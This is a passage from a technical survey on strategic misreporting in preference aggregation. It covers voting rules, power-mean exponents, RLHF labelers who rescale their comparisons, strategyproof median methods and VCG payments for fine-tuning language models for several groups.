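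However, the ordinary median ignores how far away people's ideals are. If just over half of voters want 1 and the others want 0, it gives 1, whereas average voting gives about 0.5. Renault and Trannoy find that average voting has the narrower range of possible outcomes when the true average lies between 0.25 and 0.75. But average voting doesn't always come closer to the true average than the median does. In one of their examples, 60% of people have ideals spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and the rest want exactly 0.4. The true average is 0.28, the median is 0.33 and average voting gives 0.4.

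The maximin rule has a similar equilibrium. If everyone's reward falls with distance in the same way, maximin selects the midpoint between the lowest and highest reported ideals. When some people want less than 0.5 and others want more, the two sides report 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0.5. When everyone wants less than 0.5, the person with the highest ideal can get exactly that outcome by reporting twice their ideal. Lying moves the outcome by at most 0.25, the same maximum as under averaging. But the final outcome depends on at most the two most extreme people, just as it does when everyone is honest.

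### Extreme reports about the best and worst policies

When stakeholders rate separate policies, the corresponding lie is to give their favourite the highest permitted score and their least favourite the lowest. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) call this extremization in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, and show that it never hurts a person under a rule that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards. Raising the favourite's score can only move the choice to the favourite, and lowering the least favourite's score can only move the choice away from the least favourite.

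The same reasoning works at every exponent if the developer picks one policy from a fixed list, because a power mean never falls when a reported reward rises. With only two policies, everyone gives their preferred policy the top score and the other the bottom score. The result is majority rule at every exponent, including maximin if leximin breaks its ties.

When every stakeholder misreports, all of them can end up worse off. Suppose three stakeholders face three decisions between policies K and L, with reports limited to the range from 0.1 to 1. In each decision, a different stakeholder values L at 1 and K at 0.1, while the other two value K at 0.6 and L at 0.5. With honest reports, every exponent selects L each time, and each stakeholder's rewards add up to 2. If everyone instead reports 1 for the policy they prefer and 0.1 for the other, K wins each decision by two votes to one, and each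 stakeholder's total falls to 1.3.

Kikuchi and Koriyama describe a related dilemma from their earlier work, in which groups such as states divide their voting weight between two options. Each group does best by putting all its weight on the option its members prefer, but all the groups would do better under a different arrangement.

Their theorem shows that no cleverly designed rule avoids the problem entirely. It considers people whose rewards from each option lie between 0 and 1 and are private, with no payments between people. The only assumption about the rewards is, roughly, that every combination is possible and exact ties almost never occur. The theorem asks for two properties:

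- No other rule gives everyone at least as high an expected reward, and someone a higher one, before people learn their own preferences.
- Honesty is each person's best strategy on average if everyone else is honest.

Only a dictatorship has both properties. The proof first shows that any rule that meets the efficiency condition maximizes a weighted sum of rewards. If more than one person has positive weight, at least one of them has no more than half the total, and that person gains on average by extremizing.

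A power mean with p below 1, applied separately to each set of reports, fails the efficiency condition because it doesn't maximize a weighted sum. A developer who values equality may accept that. But the extremization argument shows that such a rule also fails to make honesty the best strategy, at least when it must choose a single policy.

Truthful rules can still use some information about intensity. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, studies settings with three or more options, each equally likely to be anyone's favourite, where people's preferences are independent and follow the same distribution. With three options, Kim's rule scores each person's favourite 1 and their least favourite 0, and the person chooses between two permitted scores for the middle option. Honesty is the best strategy on average, and total expected reward is higher than under any rule that uses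 only rankings. The middle score indicates roughly how attractive each person finds a compromise, but not whether one person cares more than another overall.

When decisions are repeated, linking them can also discourage exaggeration. In a 2007 result cited by Kim and by Kikuchi and Koriyama, Jackson and Sonnenschein link many independent decisions and require each person's reports to match the known distribution of their preferences. In the example with K and L, each stakeholder could claim a strong preference in only one of the three decisions, so exaggerating in one would use up the claim they need in another. The method comes close to full efficiency when there are many decisions, but the developer has to know how often people really feel strongly.

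### How much people exaggerate in experiments

Equilibrium predictions assume that people find the best lie. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, tested this assumption with 120 participants in a Karlsruhe laboratory. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the outcome came to it.

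Half the groups used the mean of the proposals. The others used a normalized median, which takes the median proposal for each project and scales the results to fit the budget. Participants voted for five rounds knowing only their own ideal and for three rounds knowing everyone's, and they repeated this for three different sets of ideals.

| Result | Mean | Normalized median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 6% | 19% |
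| Votes that matched the predicted equilibrium | 36% | 17% |
| Efficient outcomes when participants knew everyone's ideals | 65% | 89% |
| Average payoff per round | 33.3 | 39.3 |

Participants quickly learned to exaggerate under the mean. When they knew only their own ideals, honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, excluding the one role for which honesty was the predicted strategy. But they didn't always find the best exaggeration. In one set of ideals, a participant wanted to divide the money 30, 15 and 55 among three projects. The predicted strategy was to put everything on the first project, because the other votes already gave the third more than this participant wanted. In this set, 11% of votes matched the equilibrium, although 28% were best responses to the previous round.

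Puppe and Rollmann chose the ideals so that both rules had the same predicted outcome, yet payoffs differed. Mistakes in how people lied, or in how they responded to others' lies, evidently reduced payoffs more under the mean.

The normalized median didn't make people vote honestly, even though honesty was the predicted strategy for 18 of the 20 roles. About 60% of votes were still best responses to honest votes by the others, because most people could not change the median and so lost nothing by lying. Two roles offered a profitable manipulation, but it was hard to work out and no participant found it.

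The evidence from an earlier experiment is less clear. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had participants vote on the quantity of a public good and set it at the mean of the votes. Renault and Trannoy report that the participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences and that the outcome fell between the predictions for honest and strategic voting. Puppe and Rollmann instead cite the experiment as consistent with their own finding that people vote for extremes when the best strategy is easy to see.

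These experiments concern means and medians, where people gain by exaggerating in the direction they want. Under an inequality-averse rule, they would have to discover that it helps to understate their satisfaction, even with their favourite policy. The results for harder strategies suggest that fewer people would work this out.

People also seem to exaggerate less outside the laboratory. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students to vote in groups of 17 on how to divide 100 euros between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Some groups used the mean of the votes and others the median. They concluded that strategic voting was much rarer than laboratory results suggest. The students voted once, received no payment that depended on the outcome and didn't know what the others wanted, any of which could explain the difference.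 People who rate a chatbot's answers may be in a similar position, since they seldom see how their ratings change the model.

Organizations with money at stake behave more like the laboratory participants. French firms must pay a training tax but can choose how to divide it among teaching institutions, which amounts to a weighted average vote. Renault and Trannoy report that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to a single institution, as the equilibrium predicts, though a small firm might also do this to save effort. Banks had a more direct motive to misreport when they submitted the estimates behind LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated as a trimmed mean. Rausser and colleagues note that the resulting charges of manipulation led to huge settlements.

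## Constructed cases in reinforcement learning from human feedback

### Reporting a scale without reporting numbers

Laboratory voters, firms and banks submit numbers, but RLHF labelers usually just pick the better of two answers, so they misreport their scale by changing how consistently they choose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeler with a reward gap of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time. The labeler can exaggerate the gap to 2 by picking it 88% of the time, or understate it as 0.5 by picking it 62% of the time.

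In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, honesty requires a labeler with a reward gap of 1 between two answers to pick the worse one 27% of the time. A labeler who always picks the better answer appears to have an infinite gap, which the model rules out by capping the size of the reward parameters.

Shrinking the reported scale takes no skill. If a labeler with a reward gap of 1 tosses a coin for 47% of the comparisons and answers the rest honestly, they pick the better answer 62% of the time, and the developer infers half the true gap. When the exponent is negative, a careless labeler can therefore gain weight in the power mean without meaning to.

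### The developer's choice of zero

Comparisons do not determine the zero point of a labeler's reward scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that the zero point can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any Bradley-Terry probability. The convention the developer uses to set the zero point affects which misreports benefit the labeler.

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its measured features, with no constant added. Choosing more consistently therefore multiplies all of a labeler's rewards by the same factor c, which multiplies their weight by cᵖ.

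The constant C₀ that Zhong and colleagues add to keep rewards positive changes this. It is larger than any value the weighted sum can take, and a labeler who exaggerates stretches their rewards away from it in both directions. Below C₀, this is the downward stretch from a fixed top described earlier, which raises the effective weight at every exponent. Above C₀, it is the upward stretch from a fixed floor, so a little more exaggeration raises the weight at a reported reward v when

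p > −C₀/(v − C₀).

The method accepts only rewards below 2C₀, so this threshold is always below −1. A labeler can therefore safely exaggerate up to the method's limit at any exponent from −1 to 1, including the Nash rule (p = 0).

### Two profitable misreports

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither the utilitarian method nor MaxMin-RLHF is strategyproof by constructing an example for each. Both examples have two labelers and two possible answers, a and b. Answer a scores 1/2 on each of two features, while b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. The developer has enough comparisons to learn the reported weights exactly.

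The first example uses the utilitarian method. Labeler 1 values only the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 values only the second, with weights (0, 1). Under honest reports, the total reward is 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so the developer picks a. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike a feature they don't care about, their reported reward for a falls to 0. The totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the developer picks b, and labeler 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Labeler 1 could also get b chosen by multiplying their honest weights by any factor above 2.

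In the MaxMin-RLHF example, labeler 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2) instead.

| Answer | Labeler 1's true reward | Labeler 2's true reward | Minimum if both are honest | Minimum if labeler 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The same misreport moves the choice from a to b and brings labeler 1 the same gain. But labeler 1 could simply shrink their rewards, since multiplying them by any factor below 3/4 makes the minimum for a lower than the minimum for b.

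These two lies have opposite effects on direct comparisons between a and b. An honest labeler 1 picks b 56% of the time. Reporting (1, −1) raises this to 68%, while shrinking lowers it to less than 55%. Both lies work because they lower the reported reward for a, which the developer infers partly from comparisons involving other answers.

The MaxMin example also requires the developer to choose a single answer. If the policy can randomize, as the paper's definitions allow, the best policy for the report (1, −1) gives b with probability 4/7, and labeler 1's expected reward rises only to about 0.64. If labeler 1 instead halves their reported rewards, the policy gives b every time.

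### The same two answers at every exponent

The MaxMin example can also show how the profitable lie changes with p. Multiplying every reward by 8 does not change which answer is chosen and gives rounder numbers, with (4, 4) for answer a and (6, 3) for answer b. Labeler 1 now prefers b by 2 and, if honest, picks it 88% of the time. Labeler 2 prefers a by 1 and, if honest, picks it 73% of the time.

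The harmonic mean of 6 and 3 is 4, so the answers tie at p = −1. With honest reports, b wins when p is above −1 and a wins when it is below. The table shows how the disappointed labeler can reverse the choice by rescaling.

| Exponent p | Honest choice | Who wants the other answer | Rescaling factor needed | How often they must pick their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | Labeler 2 | Above 2 | Over 88%, up from 73% |
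| 0.5 | b | Labeler 2 | Above 2.81 | Over 94%, up from 73% |
| 0 | b | Labeler 2 | Nothing works | – |
| −0.5 | b | Labeler 2 | Below 0.71 | Under 67%, down from 73% |
| −2 | a | Labeler 1 | Below 0.85 | Under 84%, down from 88% |
| −5 | a | Labeler 1 | Below 0.77 | Under 82%, down from 88% |
| minus infinity (maximin) | a | Labeler 1 | Below 0.75 | Under 82%, down from 88% |

At negative exponents, labelers get their favourite answer by choosing it slightly less often. With 100 comparisons, the drop labeler 1 needs under maximin is about two standard errors, so a developer would struggle to distinguish the misreport from chance variation.

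The row for p = 0 depends on the zero point. Suppose the developer adds a constant of 12, as in the method of Zhong and colleagues, so that answer a gives (16, 16) and answer b gives (18, 15). The Nash rule still picks answer b if both labelers are honest, by 270 to 256. If labeler 2 exaggerates by a factor of 2.5, picking answer a 92% of the time, their reported rewards become 22 for answer a and 19.5 for answer b. Answer a then wins by 352 to 351.

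### The damage from one liar and the cost of preventing it

A single strategic labeler can destroy almost all the value that the utilitarian method produces. A version of the construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues has eleven labelers and a method that accepts weights of up to 10. Ten labelers give the first feature a weight of 1, and the eleventh gives the second feature a weight of 1. Answer a scores almost 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others. Answer b scores 0.01 on the second feature and almost 1 on a third, which no labeler values.

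Honest reports select a, with a total reward of almost 10. But if the eleventh labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 10, b comes out very slightly ahead of a in the reported totals. The liar's true reward rises from 0 to 0.01, and the other ten get nothing.

The construction works because the cap on weights lets one labeler claim as much intensity as the other ten have together. Range normalization would prevent this particular lie, since *a* would win by ten to one. If everyone's true weights were close to the cap, one liar could do much less damage.

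Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. The proof turns elections into RLHF problems and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which a deterministic voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. In a dictatorship, the dictator's favourite may give a reward of 1 to the dictator and almost 0 to everyone else, even if the dictator's second choice would give about 1 to everyone. Choosing the favourite then yields a total reward of about 1 when about k was possible.

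The proof is less secure for policies that randomize. It relies on a later theorem by Allan Gibbard about voting rules that use only rankings. The theorem requires honesty to be optimal for every set of rewards consistent with a ranking, but the construction assigns just one set to each ranking, so it doesn't establish that condition. A randomized rule that uses the strength of preferences might therefore do better than 1/k. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) notes that explicitly describing all strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected reward is a long-standing open problem.

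If no reward is negative, a developer can pick one of the k labelers at random and use that labeler's favourite policy. Each labeler then receives at least 1/k of their highest reward on average, so the expected total is at least 1/k of the best possible total.

### Taking the median of the reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k limit by assuming that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, so the achievable combinations form a box. A chatbot would satisfy this assumption if, for example, its answers could have any mixture of detail and humour. The examples above don't satisfy it, because they offer only two fixed combinations.

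Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate reward model to each labeler's comparisons by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) and draws a confidence region around each labeler's estimated weights. For every combination of weights from those regions, it takes the median weight on each feature. It scores a policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians and picks the policy with the highest score.

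When each feature can vary independently within a fixed range, the best policy sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median weight is negative. Suppose three labelers give detail weights of 0.2, 0.5 and −3, and the level of detail can range from −1 to 1. The median is 0.2, so the developer chooses maximum detail. The third labeler gains nothing by claiming a weight of −100, because the median would still be 0.2.

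The drawback of that immunity is that the rule ignores how strongly the minority feels, as in the median votes discussed earlier. It selects maximum detail, which gives the three labelers a total reward of −2.3, while minimum detail would give them 2.3.

If the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly, the method is strategyproof. With n comparisons per labeler and d features, the most a labeler can gain by misreporting is at most proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The bound also depends on how well the labeler's comparisons cover every policy the developer might choose, whereas performance guarantees for ordinary RLHF require coverage of only the best policy. Labelers can't affect this coverage because it depends on the questions, not their answers.

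The small incentive to inflate that can remain under a median comes from estimation error. Noise can make a weak positive weight look negative, and a labeler can reduce that risk by exaggerating the weight.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the loss in average reward by a term proportional to √(d/k) plus one proportional to k√(d/n). Keeping the second term constant while adding labelers requires the number of comparisons per labeler to grow with k². The first term is supposed to vanish in large groups, because the preprint's proof treats the median weight as approaching the mean. The median does approach the mean if opinions are spread symmetrically around the mean, but it may not in a lopsided population. If a thousand labelers held each of the three weights on detail, the median would still be 0.2 and the mean about −0.77, so the developer would still choose the wrong level of detail.

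### Averaging exponentials of rewards

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a different one-parameter family to combine rewards:

A_α = (1/α) · log((e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N).

This becomes the plain average as α approaches 0 and the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. Positive values of α give more weight to the best-off labelers.

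A_α is the logarithm of the power mean of e^r with exponent α. Adding s to a labeler's rewards multiplies every e^r by e^s, which gives that labeler an effective weight of e^(αs). Shifting rewards therefore has the same effect here as rescaling them does for power means, and it has no effect on the choice when A_α is the plain average. With rewards of (4, 4) for a and (6, 3) for b, the choice under honest reports changes at about α = −0.48.

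| Parameter α | Honest choice | Who wants the other answer | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | Labeler 2 | Add more than 2.31 |
| 0 | b | Labeler 2 | Nothing works |
| −0.25 | b | Labeler 2 | Subtract more than 1.30 |
| −1 | a | Labeler 1 | Subtract more than 0.69 |
| minus infinity | a | Labeler 1 | Subtract more than 1 |

Labelers who only compare answers can't shift their rewards, but they can still rescale them. Slightly inflating the scale raises the weight at reward u whenever αu > −1, which is always true at α = 0. So this family, too, has no value of α that protects against both inflating and deflating the scale.

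Park and colleagues also consider feedback in which labelers state their probability of preferring each answer. The developer takes a power mean of the stated probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. In their example, one labeler prefers the first answer with probability 0.6, and all the others prefer it with probability 0.2. With an exponent of minus infinity, honest reports produce a pooled probability of 1/3 for the first answer. If the first labeler instead claims 13/15 (about 0.87), the pooled probability becomes exactly the 0.6 they wanted.

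When people report rewards under maximin, a liar gains by shrinking them, but here the liar gains by exaggerating. With two answers, a higher probability for one means a lower probability for the other, so exaggerating makes the labeler appear less satisfied with the answer they dislike, and the minimum rule is sensitive to that. A more extreme report never moves the pooled opinion away from the labeler's side at any exponent, so the exponent affects only how much one labeler can achieve, not which direction is profitable. With nine others at 0.2, the results are as follows.

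| Exponent | Pooled probability if everyone is honest | What the tenth labeler must claim to reach 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | Impossible, since claiming 1 gives only 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.230 | 0.99999993 |
| −1 | 0.228 | 0.983 |
| minus infinity | 0.333 | 0.867 |

The required claim in the last row would be the same with 999 other labelers. Park and colleagues respond to such lies by charging labelers for their effect on everyone else.

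### When the developer pools all comparisons

All these methods track who gave which label. Standard RLHF doesn't, and fits a single reward model to the pooled comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues work out how the resulting model treats each labeler. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that training and use involve the same mix of questions, and that the model answers at random, with the probabilities its learned rewards imply. Under these assumptions, each labeler gets the same reward on average as if the model drew a labeler at random for every question and gave the answer that labeler would pick.

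Labelers should therefore exaggerate as much as possible. Suppose ten labelers answer the same question equally often, and one has a gap of 1. If that labeler always picks their preferred answer instead of picking it 73% of the time, the model gives that answer 2.7 percentage points more often. Exaggerating helps the labeler whatever the others do.

When every labeler chooses with complete consistency, there is no reward scale to misreport, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in this limit. More generally, they show that a developer can remove the incentive to misreport by recording only which answer each labeler prefers to each question and deciding by vote. The vote may be a majority or a lottery, as long as extra support for an answer never makes it less likely.

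This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Siththaranjan and two co-authors. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarizes it, pooled training implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, and annotators may gain by misreporting. The results differ because the developer uses the rewards differently. If the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, annotators can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last. This doesn't help in the setting Wojtowicz and colleagues study, where each comparison affects the model's behaviour in proportion to the votes.

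Ignoring the intensity of preferences can leave a group much worse off. Suppose one labeler prefers answer K to answer L by a gap of 100, and nine prefer L by a gap of 1 each. Following a randomly chosen labeler gives L 90% of the time, which is worse for the group than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from such lotteries has no limit. This doesn't contradict the 1/k guarantee above, because they measure rewards relative to a coin toss, which allows negative rewards.

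They also applied the lottery to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot choices came from 2,387 annotators. The lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total, because minorities with strong preferences generally didn't face majorities with weak ones. They assumed the recorded choices were honest, so the analysis measures how much the lottery loses, not how much people would lie without it.

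Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose maximizing average reward while keeping every labeler above a minimum, again measured relative to a coin toss. Here too the profitable lie reverses, depending on the sign of the minimum. If the minimum is −1 and a labeler doubles their reported rewards, the developer must keep their true reward above −0.5. If the minimum is 1, doubling would lower the minimum on their true reward to 0.5, while halving would raise it to 2. If the minimum is zero, rescaling doesn't change it, but inflating still increases the labeler's weight in the average.

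## Payments for truthful reports and fine-tuning experiments

Median and voting rules ignore how strongly stakeholders feel, so stakeholders can't gain by exaggerating. Payments let a developer keep using that information. Stakeholders can report any intensity, but they pay when their report changes the outcome in a way that makes someone else worse off.

### Charging for the loss to others

The standard scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. The developer picks the policy with the highest total reported reward. Each stakeholder then pays an amount equal to the loss they cause the others, which is the highest total the others could have had without them minus the total the others actually get.

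In the opening example, group A's rewards for policies X, Y and Z were 8, 4 and 3, and group B's were 1, 5 and 7. Suppose a unit of reward is worth one unit of money to both groups. Without A, the developer would pick Z, which is worth 7 to B.

| A's report | Choice | A's true reward | B's loss, which A pays | A's net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (8, 4, 3) | Z | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Doubled (16, 8, 6) | X | 8 | 6 | 2 |

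With payments, doubling therefore leaves A worse off than honesty.

B also pays, even though both groups are honest. A would get 8 from X if B were absent but gets only 3 from Z, so B pays 5 and keeps a net reward of 2. B can't do better by lying, because it would pay 4 for Y and nothing for X, and either would leave it with a net reward of 1.

The scheme works because A's net reward from any policy is A's true reward plus B's reported reward, minus 7, and A can't affect the 7. If A is honest, the developer chooses the policy that maximizes this net reward. Therefore, no misreport of any kind can earn A more than honesty, whatever B reports.

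### Which exponents payments can support

At other exponents, the answer depends on what stakeholders can misreport. Suppose first that they can only rescale their rewards, as in the division problem, where a developer splits one unit between two stakeholders. One stakeholder honestly reports a value of 1 per unit. At p = −1, the other gets half the unit by reporting 1 and a third by reporting 4.

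Someone whose true value is 4 would gain 0.67 by getting half the resource instead of a third, so the developer must charge at least 0.67 extra for the half. Someone whose true value is 1 would gain only 0.17, so they would claim a value of 4 if the extra charge exceeded 0.17. No payment satisfies both conditions. The same conflict arises at every negative exponent, because the rule gives less to people who value the resource more, and they would pay the most for it.

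When p is between 0 and 1, the rule gives more to stakeholders who report higher values, and the developer can charge for the increase to make truthful reporting the best choice. At p = 0.5, one such charge for reporting a value of a is ln(1 + a) − a/(1 + a). A stakeholder whose true value is 1 then gets half the resource and pays 0.19, for a net reward of 0.31. Doubling the report brings two thirds of the resource but costs 0.43, which leaves 0.23. Charges that make truthful reporting the best choice exist for any set of policies, because inflating a report never lowers a stakeholder's true reward when p is positive.

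Payments are less useful if stakeholders can also misreport relative values. Suppose there are two policies, K and L, and A's true rewards could be either of two pairs.

| | Reward from K | Reward from L |
|---|---|---|
| A, first possibility | 8 | 12 |
| A, second possibility | 2 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 7 |

At every exponent up to 0, honest reports lead to K in the first case and L in the second. The price A pays for each policy can depend only on B's report, because otherwise A would choose whichever report gets that policy at the lowest price. In the first case, A prefers L by 4, so L must cost at least 4 more than K or A will lie to get it. In the second case, A prefers L by only 2, so L can cost at most 2 more than K. Again, no prices satisfy both conditions.

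The same conflict can arise with other numbers when p is between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, for example, it arises if A's first pair is 21 and 25 and B's rewards are 12.25 and 9. It never arises at p = 1, because the utilitarian rule depends only on differences in reward, and so does the decision whether L is worth its price.

Range normalization doesn't help at p ≤ 0. If we divide all the rewards in the table by 20 and add two policies, one that A rates at 1 and B at 0 and another that A rates at 0 and B at 1, everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1. But the developer never picks the added policies, and the conflict between K and L remains.

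| Exponent p | If stakeholders can only rescale | If they can report any positive rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments make honesty optimal | Payments make honesty optimal |
| Between 0 and 1 | Payments make honesty optimal | No payments work in general |
| 0 | No payments needed | No payments work in general |
| Below 0 | No payments work in general | No payments work in general |

With payments, the safest exponent is therefore 1, which is highly exposed to inflated reports without them.

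This result assumes that a charge subtracts a fixed amount from a stakeholder's reward. If the charge removes a percentage of the reward, it subtracts from the reward's logarithm, and the Nash rule (p = 0) replaces the utilitarian rule in this result. The Partial Allocation mechanism charges people this way by discarding part of each person's share.

### Roberts' theorem

A theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 shows that no cleverer payment scheme could support a very different rule. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state it with its conditions:

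- There are at least three outcomes, and the rule selects each of them for some set of reports.
- A person's value for each outcome can be any real number.
- A person's utility is their value for the outcome minus what they pay.

If some payments make honesty everyone's best strategy under these conditions, the rule must maximize a weighted sum of people's values, possibly with a fixed bonus or penalty for each outcome. The theorem requires at least three outcomes because majority voting between two is truthful without payments but doesn't maximize a weighted sum of values.

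Power means below p = 1 require positive rewards, so the second condition fails for them. Restricting the values allows other rules. Mishra and Sen repeat an example with two people, three outcomes and values between 0 and 1. If the second person would lose at least 0.5 by moving from the second outcome to the third, the first person can secure the third outcome by valuing it at least 0.5 more than the second outcome. Whether the second person loses 0.5 or 0.9 makes no difference, though it would in a weighted sum.

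However, this rule gives the third outcome special treatment. Mishra and Sen prove that a rule that must treat all outcomes alike has to maximize a weighted sum, even when values are limited to an open interval such as the positive numbers. Power means treat all policies alike, so the result applies to them. They also treat all people alike, so the weights must be equal, which leaves only p = 1.

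### When money matters differently to different people

The third condition, that utility falls in proportion to payment, is doubtful when payments are large relative to people's budgets. Suppose B in the opening example can spend only 3. Z costs B 5 and Y costs 4, so B can afford only X, its least favourite policy. B would have to understate its rewards to avoid a bill it can't pay, and the developer would pick X even though Z has the highest total reward.

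Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, work out how far the condition can be relaxed. A generalized VCG scheme still works if the extra amount a person would pay for one outcome over another doesn't depend on the price of the other. Someone who would pay 5 more for K than for L when L is free must also be willing to pay 5 more when L costs 10. As long as this holds, utility can fall faster as payments rise.

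If even one possible kind of preference violates this condition, and all the ordinary kinds are also possible, the only truthful schemes that meet a few basic requirements are dictatorships, in which one participant chooses an outcome from a fixed price list. The requirements are that the scheme doesn't randomize, can select every outcome, never pays participants, and never leaves an honest participant worse off than they would be with their least favourite outcome for free.

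Even where VCG works, it maximizes total willingness to pay, which may differ from total reward. If losing a unit of money hurts one group twice as much as another, that group will pay half as much for the same improvement, so it gets half the weight. The developer gains honest reports but gives poorer groups less influence, which is a serious drawback for anyone considering a low exponent to protect those groups.

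### Payments in language-model fine-tuning

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company maximizes the sum of the groups' average rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Reported rewards can't be negative, and the company normalizes them so that either they sum to 1 or the highest is 1.

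Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. A group that gives every output a positive reward but doesn't value them all equally can do better by understating its reward for its least favourite output, whatever the others report. With the maximum reward fixed at 1, this misreport resembles the downward stretch from a fixed top, which also helps the liar at p = 1.

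The payment follows the VCG formula, except that the company includes the drift penalty in the others' total. Reporting truthfully is then always optimal, and no truthful group ends up with a negative net reward. If the company's reward estimates are off by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model.

Calculating the payments exactly requires retraining the model without each group in turn, so ten groups would need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra runs but no longer guarantees honesty. Stopping the extra runs early would preserve the guarantee, though some payments may be negative.

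Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with Llama-2 7B, an older language model with seven billion parameters. In one game, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups cared about the faithfulness and the overall quality of summaries. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computation, they trained one model for each reward, blended these models in different proportions, and picked the best blend for each set of reports.

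The first group tried two lies. One was to multiply its reported size by a factor α, which under a weighted sum is the same as inflating all its rewards. The other was to report β times its own reward plus (1 − β) times the other group's. With β = 2, it reports twice its own reward minus the other group's. If the groups are the same size, the other group's reward cancels out of the total, and the company trains only for the first group.

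In both games, larger values of α or β raised the first group's reward, but honest reports gave the highest net reward in every setting. Sun and colleagues only plot these results, but they give numbers for further simulations, based on previously published data, with three groups that value helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The payments below are the difference between the reported gross and net rewards.

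| Group sizes | First group's report | Its reward | Its payment | Its net reward | Total for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Honest | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Size × 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Honest | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 3 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Honest | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 5.37 |
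| 3, 1, 4 | β = 2 | 2.66 | 3.70 | −1.04 | 3.54 |

In the second case, the first group nearly quadruples its reward by tripling its reported size, but this reduces the total reward for all groups by 42%. With payments included, the same misreport gives the first group a net loss.

Apart from rounding, the liar's net reward falls by as much as the total does. For example, doubling the reported size in the second case lowers both by 2.26. VCG guarantees this whenever the developer picks the best candidate exactly, so the finding that honesty wins does little more than confirm the algebra. The more informative result is how much groups can gain without payments when the candidates are real language models.

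Another simulation suggests that payments deter small lies only weakly. Sun and colleagues drew random preferences over ten outputs for five groups, then had one group shift a little of its reported reward from its least favourite output to its favourite. The results below are averages over 100,000 draws.

| Reported reward shifted | Gain without payments | Loss with payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.00001 |
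| 0.01 | 0.0087 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.0182 | 0.0056 |

The loss from the smallest lie is about 1% of the gain that the payment cancels. If the group cared 5% less about money than the company assumed, that lie would become profitable, though the largest lie would not.

### What a test of other exponents would need

All these experiments use a weighted sum (p = 1), so they can't show how the gain from lying varies with the exponent. Rerunning them with a different p wouldn't settle the question, because overstating group size and inflating rewards have the same effect only at p = 1. At p = −1, a group that overstates its size still gains weight if the company multiplies its term by its size, whereas a group that inflates its rewards loses weight. The other lie in the experiments can produce negative rewards, which power means below p = 1 can't handle. A useful test would have groups rescale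 and shift the rewards themselves.

Sun and colleagues say that their payment doesn't extend to the Nash rule or MaxMin-RLHF because those objectives don't split into a sum with one part per group. But the Nash rule does split this way, into a sum of the logarithms of the groups' rewards. The payment is hard to extend to it because groups weigh their payments against the reward itself, not its logarithm.

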